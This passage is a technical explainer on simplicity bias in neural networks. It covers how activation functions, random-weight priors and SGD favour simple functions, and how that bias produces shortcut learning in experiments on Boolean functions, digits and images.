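Tanh doesn't have this property. It leaves small totals almost unchanged and squeezes large ones towards −1 or 1. A total of 0.1 gives an output of about 0.10. Making the weights ten times larger raises the output to 0.76, and making them a hundred times larger raises it to almost exactly 1. A whole network with small weights is therefore close to a single weighted sum. As the weights grow, each unit becomes more like a switch that flips from −1 to 1, and several layers of switches can divide the inputs into many small regions with different outputs.

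The effect is even easier to see for the other two functions. The wave sin(10x) oscillates ten times as fast as sin(x), and a Gaussian bump becomes ten times narrower when its input is ten times larger. In networks like these, larger weights therefore produce higher frequencies. Layer normalisation prevents this because when all of a layer's totals double, so does their spread, and dividing by the spread cancels the change.

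### A network with no frequency bias, and an untrained GPT-2

To show that a network need not prefer low frequencies, Teney and colleagues built one that adds up sine waves of fixed frequencies. Its adjustable constants set only the strength and position of each wave, so random constants give every frequency the same expected strength, and pictures of the output look like white noise. Training can make the network fit its examples, but its outputs for other inputs are essentially random, so it has no practical use.

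ReLU networks tend to learn the low-frequency parts of a function first, and a smaller change can also remove this preference. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) reports that it disappeared when a triangular "Hat" function replaced ReLU. Three ReLU units can reproduce a Hat exactly, so ReLU networks can express the same functions, and a lack of expressive power cannot explain the difference.

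Teney and colleagues also tested GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with random weights instead of trained ones. GPT-2 is a transformer, a type of network that combines ordinary layers with attention, which lets each position in a text use information from other positions. They gave the model one random token (a word or part of a word) and had it generate 100 more, always choosing the token with the highest score. They repeated this with 1,000 sets of random weights and measured how well the sequences compressed.

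The standard GPT-2 model, which uses GELU, produced fairly simple sequences. Complexity fell with ReLU and rose with tanh and sine, much as in the smaller networks. With the Gaussian function, complexity started low but rose above that of most other functions as the signals inside the model grew. SELU behaved like ReLU in the small networks but raised complexity in GPT-2. Teney and colleagues also have no explanation for some bends in the curves for SELU, tanh and sine.

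This is good evidence that the choice of components matters in transformers too, but it is less direct than the grid experiments. A transformer's function takes a text and returns the next token, and the researchers measured the sequences produced by applying it repeatedly. They expect a simple function to generate repetitive text, so they used repetition as an indirect sign of simplicity.

### General property or chosen components?

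Valle Pérez and colleagues expect a simplicity bias in many kinds of deep network, because their bound holds under very general conditions. Teney and colleagues argue that the bias comes from particular components and is not inherent to neural networks. They suggest that it looks universal partly because engineers, through years of trial and error, have kept the components that work well on real data.

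Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, had already questioned whether the bias was universal. They repeated the seven-bit experiment with inputs of −1 and +1, drawing 10,000 networks of each kind. With ReLU, one function came up more than 10% of the time. When they used erf, an S-shaped activation function much like tanh, and made the weights large enough, no function appeared twice.

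That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a function with a probability of one in a billion would be hugely favoured among 3 × 10³⁸ functions and would still almost certainly be missing from 10,000 draws. But Yang and Salman also calculated the probabilities for infinitely wide networks. They found that a 32-layer erf network with large weights and no thresholds is equally likely to produce any "odd" function, so it has no simplicity bias apart from the restriction to odd functions. A function is odd if flipping every input bit always flips the output, as it does for a perceptron with these inputs and no threshold.

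They also proved that every infinitely wide network of this plain type has at least a very weak bias. On average, a product of k bits never gets less weight than a product of k + 2 bits, whatever the activation function. The theorem allows the weights to be equal, though. With seven bits, there are 35 products of three bits and only seven single bits, so if each gets the same weight, the products of three bits together get five times as much as the single bits.

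*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, a 2023 preprint by Mingard, Rees and colleagues, shows why the size of the bias matters as well as its existence. They sampled tanh networks with seven inputs and ten layers, and increased σ_w, the typical size of the weights, from 1 to 8. Large values put a tanh network in a chaotic regime, where small differences between two inputs grow from layer to layer.

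At σ_w = 1, the tanh networks had almost the same bias as ReLU networks. At σ_w = 8, their bias was still strong by some standards, with the simplest functions an estimated 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. But the average probability is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so even the simplest functions would turn up only about three times in 10¹⁴ draws. Almost every draw gave a complex function. Changing σ_w made little difference for ReLU networks.

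The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. In the ReLU networks and the tanh networks with σ_w = 1, the probability of an individual function roughly halves with each bit, so these effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. In the chaotic networks, the probability falls more slowly, so higher levels of complexity are more likely overall because they contain more functions.

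Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what counts as a simplicity bias. The weaker claim, that a simple function is usually more probable than a complex one, is very general and holds even in these chaotic networks. Whether that preference is strong enough to offset the much larger number of complex functions depends on the network's design. The shortcut argument requires this stronger bias, because without it a network that fits its training data could end up with almost any of the complex functions that fit.

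ReLU and tanh with moderate weights can both produce the stronger version of the bias. With ReLU, unlike tanh, the bias doesn't depend on keeping the weights small.

### A more general account

Fink (2026) proposes an explanation that involves neither ReLU nor weights. The paper, *Why AI works*, is a preprint from the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences (version 1.2, 8 January 2026). Each layer in Fink's networks has k units. Each unit reads all k outputs of the previous layer and computes a Boolean function of them, chosen uniformly at random from all the possibilities.

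With k = 2, one layer of two units and a final unit can be filled in 16³ = 4,096 ways. Of these, 680 produce "always 0", while only 168 produce each function that outputs 1 on half its inputs. An equal split would give every function 256. With three layers before the final unit, the probability is 31% for "always 0" and 2.3% for each of the half-and-half functions. Fink derives a formula for these probabilities at any depth, and it matches complete counts for small networks and random samples for larger ones.

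This happens because layers lose information. If two inputs produce the same bits throughout one layer, they also produce the same bits in every later layer. More inputs merge this way as layers are added. For larger k, the distribution of the number of 1s first flattens until all counts except the two extremes are about equally likely, which resembles the perceptron theorem. At much greater depth, the constant functions dominate.

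Fink presents this as a possible explanation of why neural networks favour simple models, but "simple" in his paper means having very few or very many 1s. The probability of a function depends only on how many 1s it has, so "copy bit 1" is exactly as likely as "exclusive or". This preference, like the procedure that places 1s at random, is not enough to learn a rule.

The merging of inputs also depends on narrow layers that pass on only k bits. A wide tanh layer passes on many real numbers and can keep different inputs apart, which is why the chaotic networks don't collapse into constant functions. Fink's result supports the idea that stacking simple operations can produce low entropy without ReLU, but it doesn't explain the preference for short descriptions that Valle Pérez and colleagues observed.

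## Does the bias survive training?

A bias in random weights matters in practice only if it survives training. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), takes a small batch of examples, computes how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this with new batches. The prior P(f) is not part of this procedure, so training could keep the bias, undo it or add another.

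### Training by guesswork

Suppose someone trained a network by drawing random weights over and over and keeping only the draws that fit every training example. The functions that fit would then keep the relative frequencies they had before. If S is the training data, each function that fits it has the probability

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S),

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. Every other function has probability 0. This is Bayes' rule for data without errors. P(f | S) is called the posterior, and the guessing procedure is Bayesian sampling.

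In Bayesian sampling, the prior affects only the choice among functions that fit the training data. In the ranking that Valle Pérez and colleagues found for seven-bit functions, the tenth most common function has a prior of about 1 in 890, and the ten-thousandth about 1 in 890,000. If these are the only two functions that fit the data, sampling returns the more common one 99.9% of the time. If one more training example then rules out the more common function, the rarer one has a probability of 100%, however low its prior.

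The number of rare functions also matters. If 9,000 of them had fit the data, each about a thousand times less likely than the common function, together they would have had about 90% of the posterior probability.

### Does SGD match Bayesian sampling?

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether SGD finds functions in these proportions. In their main experiment, they trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even from odd handwritten digits, using 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection. They trained it a million times from different random weights, stopping each run once the network labelled every training image correctly, and then recorded how it labelled 100 new images. They counted each of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible ways to label those images as a separate function.

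Random weights would almost never fit 10,000 images, so the researchers couldn't guess weights directly. Instead, they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, which describes the outputs of an infinitely wide random network and allows direct sampling from the functions that fit the data.

The two methods gave very similar results. They had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under either method. A function's probabilities under the two methods were usually within a factor of ten of each other, although the average function that fits the data has a probability of only about 10⁻³⁰. On the new images, the average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for Bayesian sampling.

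Such low error rates require a strong bias, because only about 1 in 8 × 10²⁴ of the possible labellings of 100 images makes three or fewer mistakes. More than half make between 47 and 53. In a related calculation, the labellings with fewer mistakes had much higher posterior probabilities and tended to be simpler, measured by the share of images that a small change could move into the other class.

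Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement with convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, with a text network on film reviews, and with several variants of SGD. They explain this by noting that a function with a high prior occupies a large region of the space of possible weights, which training probably reaches from more starting points. If the regions differ in size by many orders of magnitude, other influences on training should rarely make it more likely to reach a smaller region than a larger one. This is a plausibility argument, and they don't claim that it holds for every learning method.

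If the argument is right, the agreement should also weaken when the prior doesn't favour a small group of functions that fit the training data, and it did when the researchers randomised 20% of the training labels. The average error was 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.8% for Bayesian sampling. Functions found by both methods made up 99.3% of the probability under Bayesian sampling but only 24.3% under training. So training still found the functions that the prior favoured, but most runs ended at functions that Bayesian sampling never produced.

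Even with clean labels, the comparison covers only functions common enough to appear in the samples, and only their behaviour on 100 or fewer new inputs. Training details also had some effect. With Adam, a variant of SGD, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Mingard and colleagues call such differences second-order, and they are small compared with the gap between a trained network and a random labelling, but more than doubling the error rate would matter to an engineer.

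### Changing the strength of the bias

A close match between trained and random networks doesn't prove that the simplicity bias causes good predictions, because some other property of the network could be responsible. A better test is to change the bias and see whether the predictions change. This is difficult with ReLU networks, whose prior barely depends on the size of the weights, but easier with tanh networks. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (*Nature Communications*, 2025) reports such a test.

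Mingard and colleagues used their seven-bit tanh networks again. They set σ_w, the typical size of the initial weights, to 1 for a simplicity bias about as strong as ReLU's, or to 8 for a weaker one. For each target function, they trained networks on 64 of the 128 rows from 1,000 random starts and measured the error on the other 64. They compared the networks with a learner that picks at random among all the functions that fit the training rows.

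| Learner | Simple targets | Very complex targets | Functions it tends to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ_w = 1 | Lowest error | Poor | Often simpler than the target |
| σ_w = 8 | Much higher error | Poor | Usually more complex than the target |
| Random choice among fitting functions | About chance | About chance | Nearly always complex |

The more strongly biased network's advantage shrank as the targets became more complex. No learner outperforms another on average across all possible targets, so the bias helps only because most of the targets people care about are simple.

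In a further experiment with 100 training rows, the researchers discarded every function whose Lempel-Ziv complexity exceeded a chosen limit. Raising the limit above the complexity of the target steadily increased the error of the random learner, because it had more wrong functions to choose from. The error of the σ_w = 1 network hardly changed. In 10,000 runs, it never found a function with a complexity above about 70, and the σ_w = 8 network never found one below about 70. (A constant function scores 7 on this scale.)

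They also tried to predict these results without training any networks. A function that is wrong on a share ε of inputs fits m random examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)^m. For example, a function that is wrong on 8 of the 128 inputs has about one chance in three of fitting 16 examples, and less than a 2% chance of fitting 64. For each level of complexity, they averaged this probability over the five functions closest to the target, then multiplied it by the prior probability of that level. The result matched the main trends in the complexity of the trained networks' functions, for both values of σ_w and for different targets and amounts of data. Using only the closest function, or the closest 50, made little difference.

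This is stronger evidence than the error rates alone because the calculation includes the network's prior and the data but not SGD. But it predicts only how complex the learned function will be, not which of the many equally complex functions the network will learn.

On images, the researchers could vary the bias but couldn't repeat the calculation. They trained plain tanh networks on 1,000 MNIST digits and 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The error rose as they increased σ_w or added layers, and for the digits they confirmed that a larger σ_w made random networks more likely to produce complex labellings. When they corrupted 25% or 50% of the digits' training labels, which makes the target more complex, the networks more strongly biased toward simplicity lost much of their advantage. These results resemble the seven-bit ones, but they are weaker evidence that the prior is the cause.

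All these experiments measure simplicity by Lempel-Ziv complexity or by how easily a small change to an image changes its label. They support the claim that a preference for regular functions survives training, but they don't separately test whether a preference for low entropy also survives.

### What networks learn first

Training can also favour simple functions because it reaches them first. A network usually changes little once it fits its training examples, so if a simple function fits them, the network may never learn a more complex one.

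At the simplest possible stage, a network ignores its input and gives the same answer every time. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) studied the best such answer. With the usual squared-error loss, this is the average of the training labels. If 90% of the labels are 0 and the rest are 1, the best constant answer is 0.1, which a cut-off at one half turns into "always 0", a function with zero entropy. If the labels are evenly balanced, the best constant answer is 0.5, which favours neither class.

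In their experiments, convolutional networks moved towards this constant answer early in training, before they responded differently to different images. So did deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation function. People learning a similar task did something comparable. For deep linear networks with thresholds, Rubruck and colleagues proved that this stage must come first if the data have a suitable symmetry. Every example adjusts the same thresholds, which strengthens whatever the examples have in common. The stage can also appear without thresholds if the inputs are correlated.

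Deep linear networks are useful here because the mathematics gives the exact course of learning. A data set can be split into patterns, each with a strength s. When the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, the network's grasp of a pattern, a, grows with time t as

a(t) = s / [1 + (s/a₀ − 1) e^(−2st/τ)],

where a₀ is its small starting value and τ sets the pace. The curve stays near zero for a while, rises quickly and levels off at s. Take two patterns with strengths 3 and 1 and a₀ = 0.001. When the stronger one is half learned, the weaker one has reached only 1.4% of its final value. The loss therefore falls in steps with plateaus between them. Theorists call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics, because on each plateau the weights are near a saddle point, where the loss is almost flat but still falls in some directions.

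A deep linear network can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, so it cannot learn more complicated functions at later steps. For nonlinear networks, Kalimeris and colleagues (2019) proposed that SGD first learns a nearly linear function and then functions of increasing complexity. Rubruck and colleagues point out that, in this account, networks keep doing well on the examples that the early, simple function got right, even if they later overfit the rest. The early solution can therefore still shape the final one.

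Rahaman and colleagues (2019) reported that ReLU networks learn the low-frequency, or slowly varying, parts of a function before the high-frequency parts. This happens because two similar inputs activate mostly the same ReLU units. When gradient descent changes the weights of those units to correct the output for one input, it also moves the output for the other in the same direction.

Suppose that correcting a network's output by 1 at either of two neighbouring inputs also moves the output at the other by 0.8 in the same direction. If both outputs are too low by the same amount, the corrections add up, so each output rises by 1.8. If one is too low and the other too high by the same amount, the corrections mostly cancel, so each output moves by only 0.2. Over many small steps, the shared error in the first case therefore shrinks nine times as fast as the opposing error in the second. When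 the shared error has fallen to 1% of its original size, 60% of the opposing error remains.

Training removes low-frequency errors much faster than high-frequency ones because a low-frequency error is nearly the same at neighbouring inputs, while a high-frequency error changes sign from one input to the next. The speed depends on how strongly the activation function links neighbouring inputs, which fits the earlier finding that replacing ReLU with a "Hat" function can remove the preference for low frequencies.

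In an infinitely wide network trained with tiny steps, these links between inputs stay fixed, and each component of the error shrinks exponentially at its own rate. The approximation based on this limit is called the neural tangent kernel. In real networks, the links change during training. Mingard and colleagues compared the approximation with real SGD on the even-or-odd digit task. The average errors were close, at 1.69% and 1.88%, but the functions the approximation produced accounted for only 65.8% of the SGD runs. The approximation therefore captures much of what training does on this task, but it misses many functions that real training often finds.

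### Architecture or gradient descent?

If random weights that fit the data already give good predictions, gradient descent might just be a fast way to find them. In this view, called the volume hypothesis, weights that fit the training data and predict well fill far more of the space than weights that fit it but predict badly.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are all you need*, showed that bad solutions exist by training small networks to fit 11 examples and get five test examples wrong. Ordinary SGD doesn't end up at such solutions. To find out whether SGD was the reason, they fitted networks without gradients. One method was the guessing procedure itself, which they call "guess and check", and another was pattern search, which tries out changes to the weights. These methods are practical only with few training examples, but in that setting the networks predicted new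 examples about as well as networks trained with SGD.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced part of that result to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which makes the outputs very large. As soon as such a network classifies its training examples correctly, its loss is tiny and so are its gradients, and SGD practically stops. Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 2,000 small convolutional ReLU networks for each method, all trained to perfect accuracy on the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7:

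| Method | Average accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| SGD with the original starting weights | 83.6% |
| SGD with standard, smaller starting weights | 96.3% |

Changing the size of the starting weights had no effect on guess and check, as the scaling property of ReLU implies. The improvement must therefore come from SGD. Peleg and Hein found that SGD pushes the boundary between the two classes further away from the training images, which helps the network classify new images. They conclude that only a small fraction, by volume, of the networks that fit these data predict as well as the SGD solutions.

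These results give both sides some support. Fitting the 16 images with random weights reduces the error from 50%, the rate for random guessing, to about 17%. SGD reduces it further, to less than 4%. The architecture accounts for most of the improvement over chance, but SGD removes more than three quarters of the remaining errors.

The result also exposes a weakness in the tanh experiments, because changing the size of the initial weights can alter the course of SGD even in a ReLU network whose prior stays the same. So when larger initial weights make a tanh network's predictions worse, a weaker simplicity bias in the prior may be only part of the reason. The seven-bit calculation partly addresses this concern because it predicted the complexity of the learned functions from the prior and the data alone, but the image experiments had no such check.

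Peleg and Hein also separated the two influences by making the networks larger. Extra width improved the SGD networks but left the random ones mostly unchanged, so they attribute that gain to SGD. Extra depth made both worse to a similar degree, so they attribute the decline to the architecture. These results come from two-class tasks with very few examples, because the computation needed for guess and check grows exponentially with the number of examples.

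*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) analyses matrix factorisation, in which a model represents a table of numbers as a product of several smaller or simpler tables. It proves that guess and check gets worse as width increases and better as depth increases. The width result makes matrix factorisation the first standard test case in which guess and check is provably inferior to gradient descent. The depth result conflicts with what Peleg and Hein saw in image networks, so neither depth trend looks like a general rule.

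For ReLU networks, the strongest theoretical support for the architectural side comes from Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*. They consider a large network of width W and depth D, with weights drawn uniformly from a fixed range and kept only if the network fits n training examples. If some smaller ReLU network of width w and depth d also explains the data, then with high probability the share of new inputs that the large network gets wrong is at most about

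wdWD / n,

leaving out constants and logarithms. The bound holds for every small network that explains the data, so the smallest one gives the best guarantee. "Simple" here means that a small ReLU network can compute the function, which is a different measure from entropy or Lempel-Ziv complexity.

The proof depends on how many ways a large network can reproduce a small one. A million weights connect two layers of 1,000 units. Copying a layer of ten units only requires setting the 10,000 weights that lead into ten of the large layer's units, with those from unneeded units close to zero. The other 99% can take almost any value. A function that requires precise values for most of the million weights occupies a far smaller share of the possible weight settings. Earlier proofs of this kind allowed only a limited set of values for each weight. Madhow and Wang extend the argument to continuous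 weights by showing that the small network still works after slight changes to its weights.

The guarantee is loose. With W = 1,000, w = 10 and three layers in each network, wdWD is 90,000, so the bound is informative only with more than 90,000 examples, and probably many more once the constants are included. A second theorem covers corrupted labels and, for suitably deep networks, bounds the error rate by roughly W times the fraction of labels that are corrupted. With 1,000 units per layer and 1% of the labels wrong, that bound is 10, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. Because the theorems concern random guessing, they show that a network can predict well without gradient descent, but not how much gradient descent helps in practice.

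## How can a bias towards simple functions produce a shortcut?

When several rules fit the training data, a network's inductive bias determines which one it learns. If one rule is an easy pattern and another is the rule the designer wanted, a bias towards simple functions can lead the network to learn the easy pattern instead. An example with seven-bit inputs shows how this works and where the argument is missing a step.

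Suppose the intended rule is the parity of bits 2, 3 and 4, so the correct output is 1 when an odd number of these bits are 1. The training data contain only the 64 inputs where bit 1 equals this parity. For example, they include 1100000, because bits 2 to 4 contain a single 1 and bit 1 is also 1, but they leave out 0100000. Copying bit 1 gives the correct output for every training example. But a network that does this gets all of the other 64 inputs wrong, while random guessing would get about half of them right.

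Copying bit 1 is a mistake only because the designer wanted a different function. Someone who wanted the network to copy bit 1 could have supplied the same training data and would be happy with the result.

### Why low entropy isn't enough

"Copy bit 1" and the parity rule each output 1 on 64 of the 128 inputs, so both have entropy 1, and the theorem about low entropy gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. This is a gap in the argument from low entropy to shortcuts. About 1.8 × 10¹⁸ functions fit the training data and output 1 on exactly 64 inputs, and all have this same entropy.

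A preference for low entropy would favour a different function, which outputs 1 only when bit 1 is 1 and the parity is odd. The correct output is 1 for 32 of the training examples, so any function that fits them must output 1 on at least 32 inputs, and this is the only one that outputs 1 on exactly 32. Its entropy is 0.81. Under the procedure described earlier, which picks the number of 1s at random and then scatters them over the truth table, this function would be about 16 million times as likely as either "copy bit 1" or the parity rule. It outputs 0 on all 64 unseen inputs, which is correct for half of them.

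The other measures of simplicity rank the three functions differently. The rule lengths below count connectives and allow "exclusive or".

| Function | Entropy | Length of rule | Lempel-Ziv complexity | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy bit 1 | 1 | 0 | 21 | 1 |
| Parity of bits 2 to 4 | 1 | 2 | 49 | 3 |
| Bit 1 is 1 and the parity is odd | 0.81 | 3 | 38.5 | 2 |

By every measure except entropy, "copy bit 1" is the simplest of the functions compared. Explaining the shortcut therefore requires a further bias, towards short descriptions or low sensitivity, that applies even among functions with the same entropy.

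### A bias among functions with equal entropy

Perceptrons have such a bias. Mingard and colleagues found that, among the functions that output 1 on 64 inputs, perceptrons favour those that copy a single input bit. But no perceptron can compute the intended rule, the parity of three bits. A fair comparison requires a network with hidden layers, which can compute both the parity and the copy.

For such networks, the general upper bound on P(f) is consistent with a bias towards "copy bit 1" over the parity rule, whose Lempel-Ziv complexity is 28 higher. If each unit of complexity halves the bound, the parity rule's bound is about 270 million times lower. But these are only upper bounds, so they don't prove that copying is more likely.

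The theorem by Yang and Salman on infinitely wide networks compares them more directly, because single bits never get less weight than products of three bits. The same ordering applies to training in very small steps, as described by the neural tangent kernel. If we write the bits as −1 and +1, "copy bit 1" is x₁ and the parity rule is x₂x₃x₄. The two are equal on every training input, so any mixture

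f(x) = a x₁ + (1 − a) x₂x₃x₄

fits the data perfectly. Let μ₁ be the weight that the network gives to single bits and μ₃ the weight it gives to products of three. Starting from an output of 0, training in this limit leads to the fitting function that minimises a²/μ₁ + (1 − a)²/μ₃. The solution is

a = μ₁ / (μ₁ + μ₃).

On the unseen inputs, x₂x₃x₄ is always the opposite of x₁, so the output is (2a − 1)x₁. If μ₁ is three times as large as μ₃, then a is ¾ and the output is half of x₁. After the cut-off at 0, the network copies bit 1, which is wrong on all 64 unseen inputs. The same would happen if μ₁ were only 1% larger than μ₃.

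The theorem also allows μ₁ and μ₃ to be equal, as they are in the 32-layer erf network with large weights. The two terms then cancel, and the network outputs 0 on every unseen input. Without the bias, the network doesn't learn the shortcut, but it doesn't learn the parity rule either.

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, studied this kind of problem more generally by withholding part of a truth table and examining what various trained models output there. For several simplified models, including linear networks, they proved that training leads to the function that fits the training data with the least weight on products of many bits. Encoder-only transformers, which read the whole input at once, tended to learn the same function in experiments, although very large learning rates and some other architectures can weaken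 the tendency. In the seven-bit example, the function with the least weight on such products is "copy bit 1".

A function chosen this way need not be a rule that anyone would write down. One of their examples is the majority vote of three people, with training data in which the first two voters never both vote no. The fitting function with the least weight on long products is

½(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃).

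The function agrees with the majority on all the training data. But when the first two voters vote no and the third votes yes, its value is +1 (yes), even though the majority voted no.

These results fill the gap for idealised networks, but none of the theorems covers an ordinary ReLU network with realistic training. *Complexity Matters* (2024) tests the same kind of conflict experimentally. The intended feature is a parity of many bits, and the competing feature is a parity of fewer bits that only partly agrees with it. The paper also trains networks on sums of x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ and so on, where they fitted the shorter products before the longer ones.

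### Slabs, digits and photographs

The best-known experiments on trained networks are in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020), which measures a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that separates the two classes as well as that feature allows. If all positive examples have values above 0.1 and all negative ones have values below −0.1, one piece is enough. If the classes alternate in five bands, or slabs, along the feature's values, the boundary needs four pieces.

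In one data set, each example consisted of 50 numbers, any one of which was enough to predict the label perfectly. For one of the numbers, a single cut separated the classes, while each of the other 49 followed a five-slab pattern. The researchers also rotated the data at random so that no feature lined up with a single input.

To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers replaced a feature's value in each test example with the value from another, randomly chosen example. This breaks the feature's connection with the label but keeps its overall distribution. When they scrambled the simplest feature this way, the network separated the classes no better than chance. When they scrambled all 49 slab features at once, it separated the classes as well as before, and the distribution of its raw scores stayed essentially the same. The result was similar with 249 slab features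 and a hidden layer of 2,000 units. The networks could use the slabs, because they reached 100% accuracy when the researchers removed the simple feature.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with images. They placed a handwritten 0 from MNIST above every CIFAR-10 photograph of an automobile and a handwritten 1 above every photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy by relying on the digit alone. Swapping the photographs did not change their answers, although a network trained only on the photographs reached 95.4% accuracy.

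Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. In their simplified data, one input always equals the label, −1 or +1. Another follows a three-slab pattern, with one class at 0 and the other at −1 or +1. After a small number of training steps, the weights on the simple input are roughly √d times as large as those on the slab input, where d is the number of inputs.

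In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) trace this result to a difference in the gradients. Each training example changes a weight by an amount that depends on the label times the input. For the simple input, this product is always 1, so every example moves the weight in the same direction. For the slab input, the product can be 1, −1 or 0, and the changes mostly cancel.

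This cancellation is a bias of gradient descent towards features that a single weighted sum can detect. It doesn't depend on the prior P(f), and it has little to do with entropy, since both classes are equally common. The experiments gave similar results with other activation functions, so this kind of shortcut isn't specific to ReLU.

### When the simple feature predicts less well

In all these examples, the shortcut fits the training data as well as the intended rule does. Shah and colleagues also tested a simple feature that was less reliable than the more complex ones. They added noise to it so that it could predict at most 95% of the labels, and combined it with 49 seven-slab features that each predicted every label. Small ReLU networks still relied on the simple feature, and their accuracy on new data was between 94% and 95%. Searching over learning rates, batch sizes and two other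 training settings didn't improve their accuracy, although the same networks reached 100% without the noisy feature.

The networks fitted between 98% and almost 100% of their training examples, which is more than the simple feature alone allows. They must have fitted the remaining examples in a way that didn't carry over to new data, most likely by memorising them. A single cut plus many memorised exceptions is hardly simpler than a seven-slab rule that fits everything. The networks favoured a simple feature as a starting point, but the complete function they ended up computing may not have been simple. That fits the idea that networks learn an easy function early and then correct its errors.

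In the seven-bit example, whether a learner keeps the shortcut can depend on how we measure simplicity. Suppose we add one of the unseen inputs to the training data. "Copy bit 1" no longer fits, but "copy bit 1 except on this input" does. That rule needs six connectives, while the parity rule needs two, so a learner that preferred the shortest rule would switch to parity after a single counterexample. But each exception raises average sensitivity by only 10/128, or about 0.08, so copying with 25 exceptions still has a lower sensitivity than parity. A network with a bias towards low sensitivity could therefore keep the shortcut despite many counterexamples.

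Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, ran a similar comparison with strings of 32 bits. Half of the bits carried a feature that one weighted sum can extract, and the other half carried one that requires computing an "exclusive or". The harder feature matched the label 90% of the time, while the reliability of the easier one varied from 50% to 100%. In some cases, the easier feature suppressed the harder one inside the network despite being less reliable.

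### The reviewers' objection

Shah and colleagues suggested that the same bias might explain why networks fail when conditions change and why tiny, deliberate alterations to an image can fool them. NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, published their paper, *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, in 2020 along with its reviews, in which three of the four reviewers raised concerns about the scope of the evidence.

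One reviewer pointed out that one can always construct a data set on which a given inductive bias fails, so such a data set proves little unless it resembles real data. The same reviewer asked how anyone knew that handwritten digits were simpler than photographs, since the number of straight pieces was known only for the artificial data. Another thought the word "explains" was too strong for results on toy data. A third suggested that the cross-entropy loss, the standard measure of error for classification, might be part of the cause, because earlier work had found that networks trained with a modified loss learned more than the simplest solution.

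These objections concern the breadth of the claim. The reviewers largely accepted the experiments, and the conference accepted the paper. In reply to the reviewers, Shah and colleagues agreed to acknowledge that their results apply to specific, constructed data sets and not necessarily in general.

Nobody has a general definition of a feature. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) say in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that this is why research on extreme simplicity bias had relied on artificially combined images, where the features are obvious. They propose a rigorous definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

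### Which of several cues wins

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) used generated pictures whose features are easier to compare. The pictures showed simple shapes that varied in colour, size, shape and orientation, with each property divided into three classes. In the training set, the four properties always varied together, so any of them predicted the label perfectly. The test set contained all the other combinations. For example, if small shapes were labelled 1 in training, triangles 2 and blue shapes 3, the label a network gave to a small blue triangle would indicate which property it had learned to use.

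The researchers trained three kinds of network ten times each. An ordinary ReLU network and a vision transformer relied almost entirely on colour, and their accuracy on the other properties was about one third, which is chance level. A convolutional network also preferred colour but made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. When colour was left out of the comparison, size became the dominant cue.

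To estimate the complexity of each cue, they looked for the smallest convolutional network that could learn it with less than 1% training error:

| Cue | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Size | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | More than 273,000 |

The order matches which cues the networks tend to use. Scimeca and colleagues explain this with the bound on P(f). They argue that simple cues correspond to many more settings of the weights, so training is more likely to end at a setting that uses a simple cue. To test this, they trained networks to use one cue, then shifted the weights by random amounts and retrained the networks on the ambiguous data. Networks that relied on colour returned to it even after large shifts, while those that relied on other cues increasingly switched to colour.

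This is good evidence that solutions based on colour occupy a large region of the possible weights. The evidence for a link to description length is weaker. The number of parameters a convolutional network needs for a cue depends partly on the architecture, so a cue can score as simple because it suits that architecture. Shape solutions also tolerated larger shifts than size solutions, which is the reverse of the order in the table. With only four cues, a matching order could have other causes, such as how prominent each cue is in the image.

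When ethnicity, gender and age predicted the label equally well in photographs of faces, the networks tended to use ethnicity more than gender, and gender more than age. These preferences were less extreme than the one for colour. None of the three attributes fully accounted for the networks' accuracy on images like those in training, so the networks probably also used a cue that the researchers hadn't labelled. A shortcut based on ethnicity could do real harm without showing up in the standard accuracy figures.

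### Low frequencies in images of textures

Şirin and colleagues come closer to answering the reviewers, because they use real images and don't combine them artificially. Their main data sets include microscope images of tissue, pictures of fabrics and photographs of the ground. In such images the fine, repeated pattern identifies the class, while shading and camera effects vary slowly across the picture.

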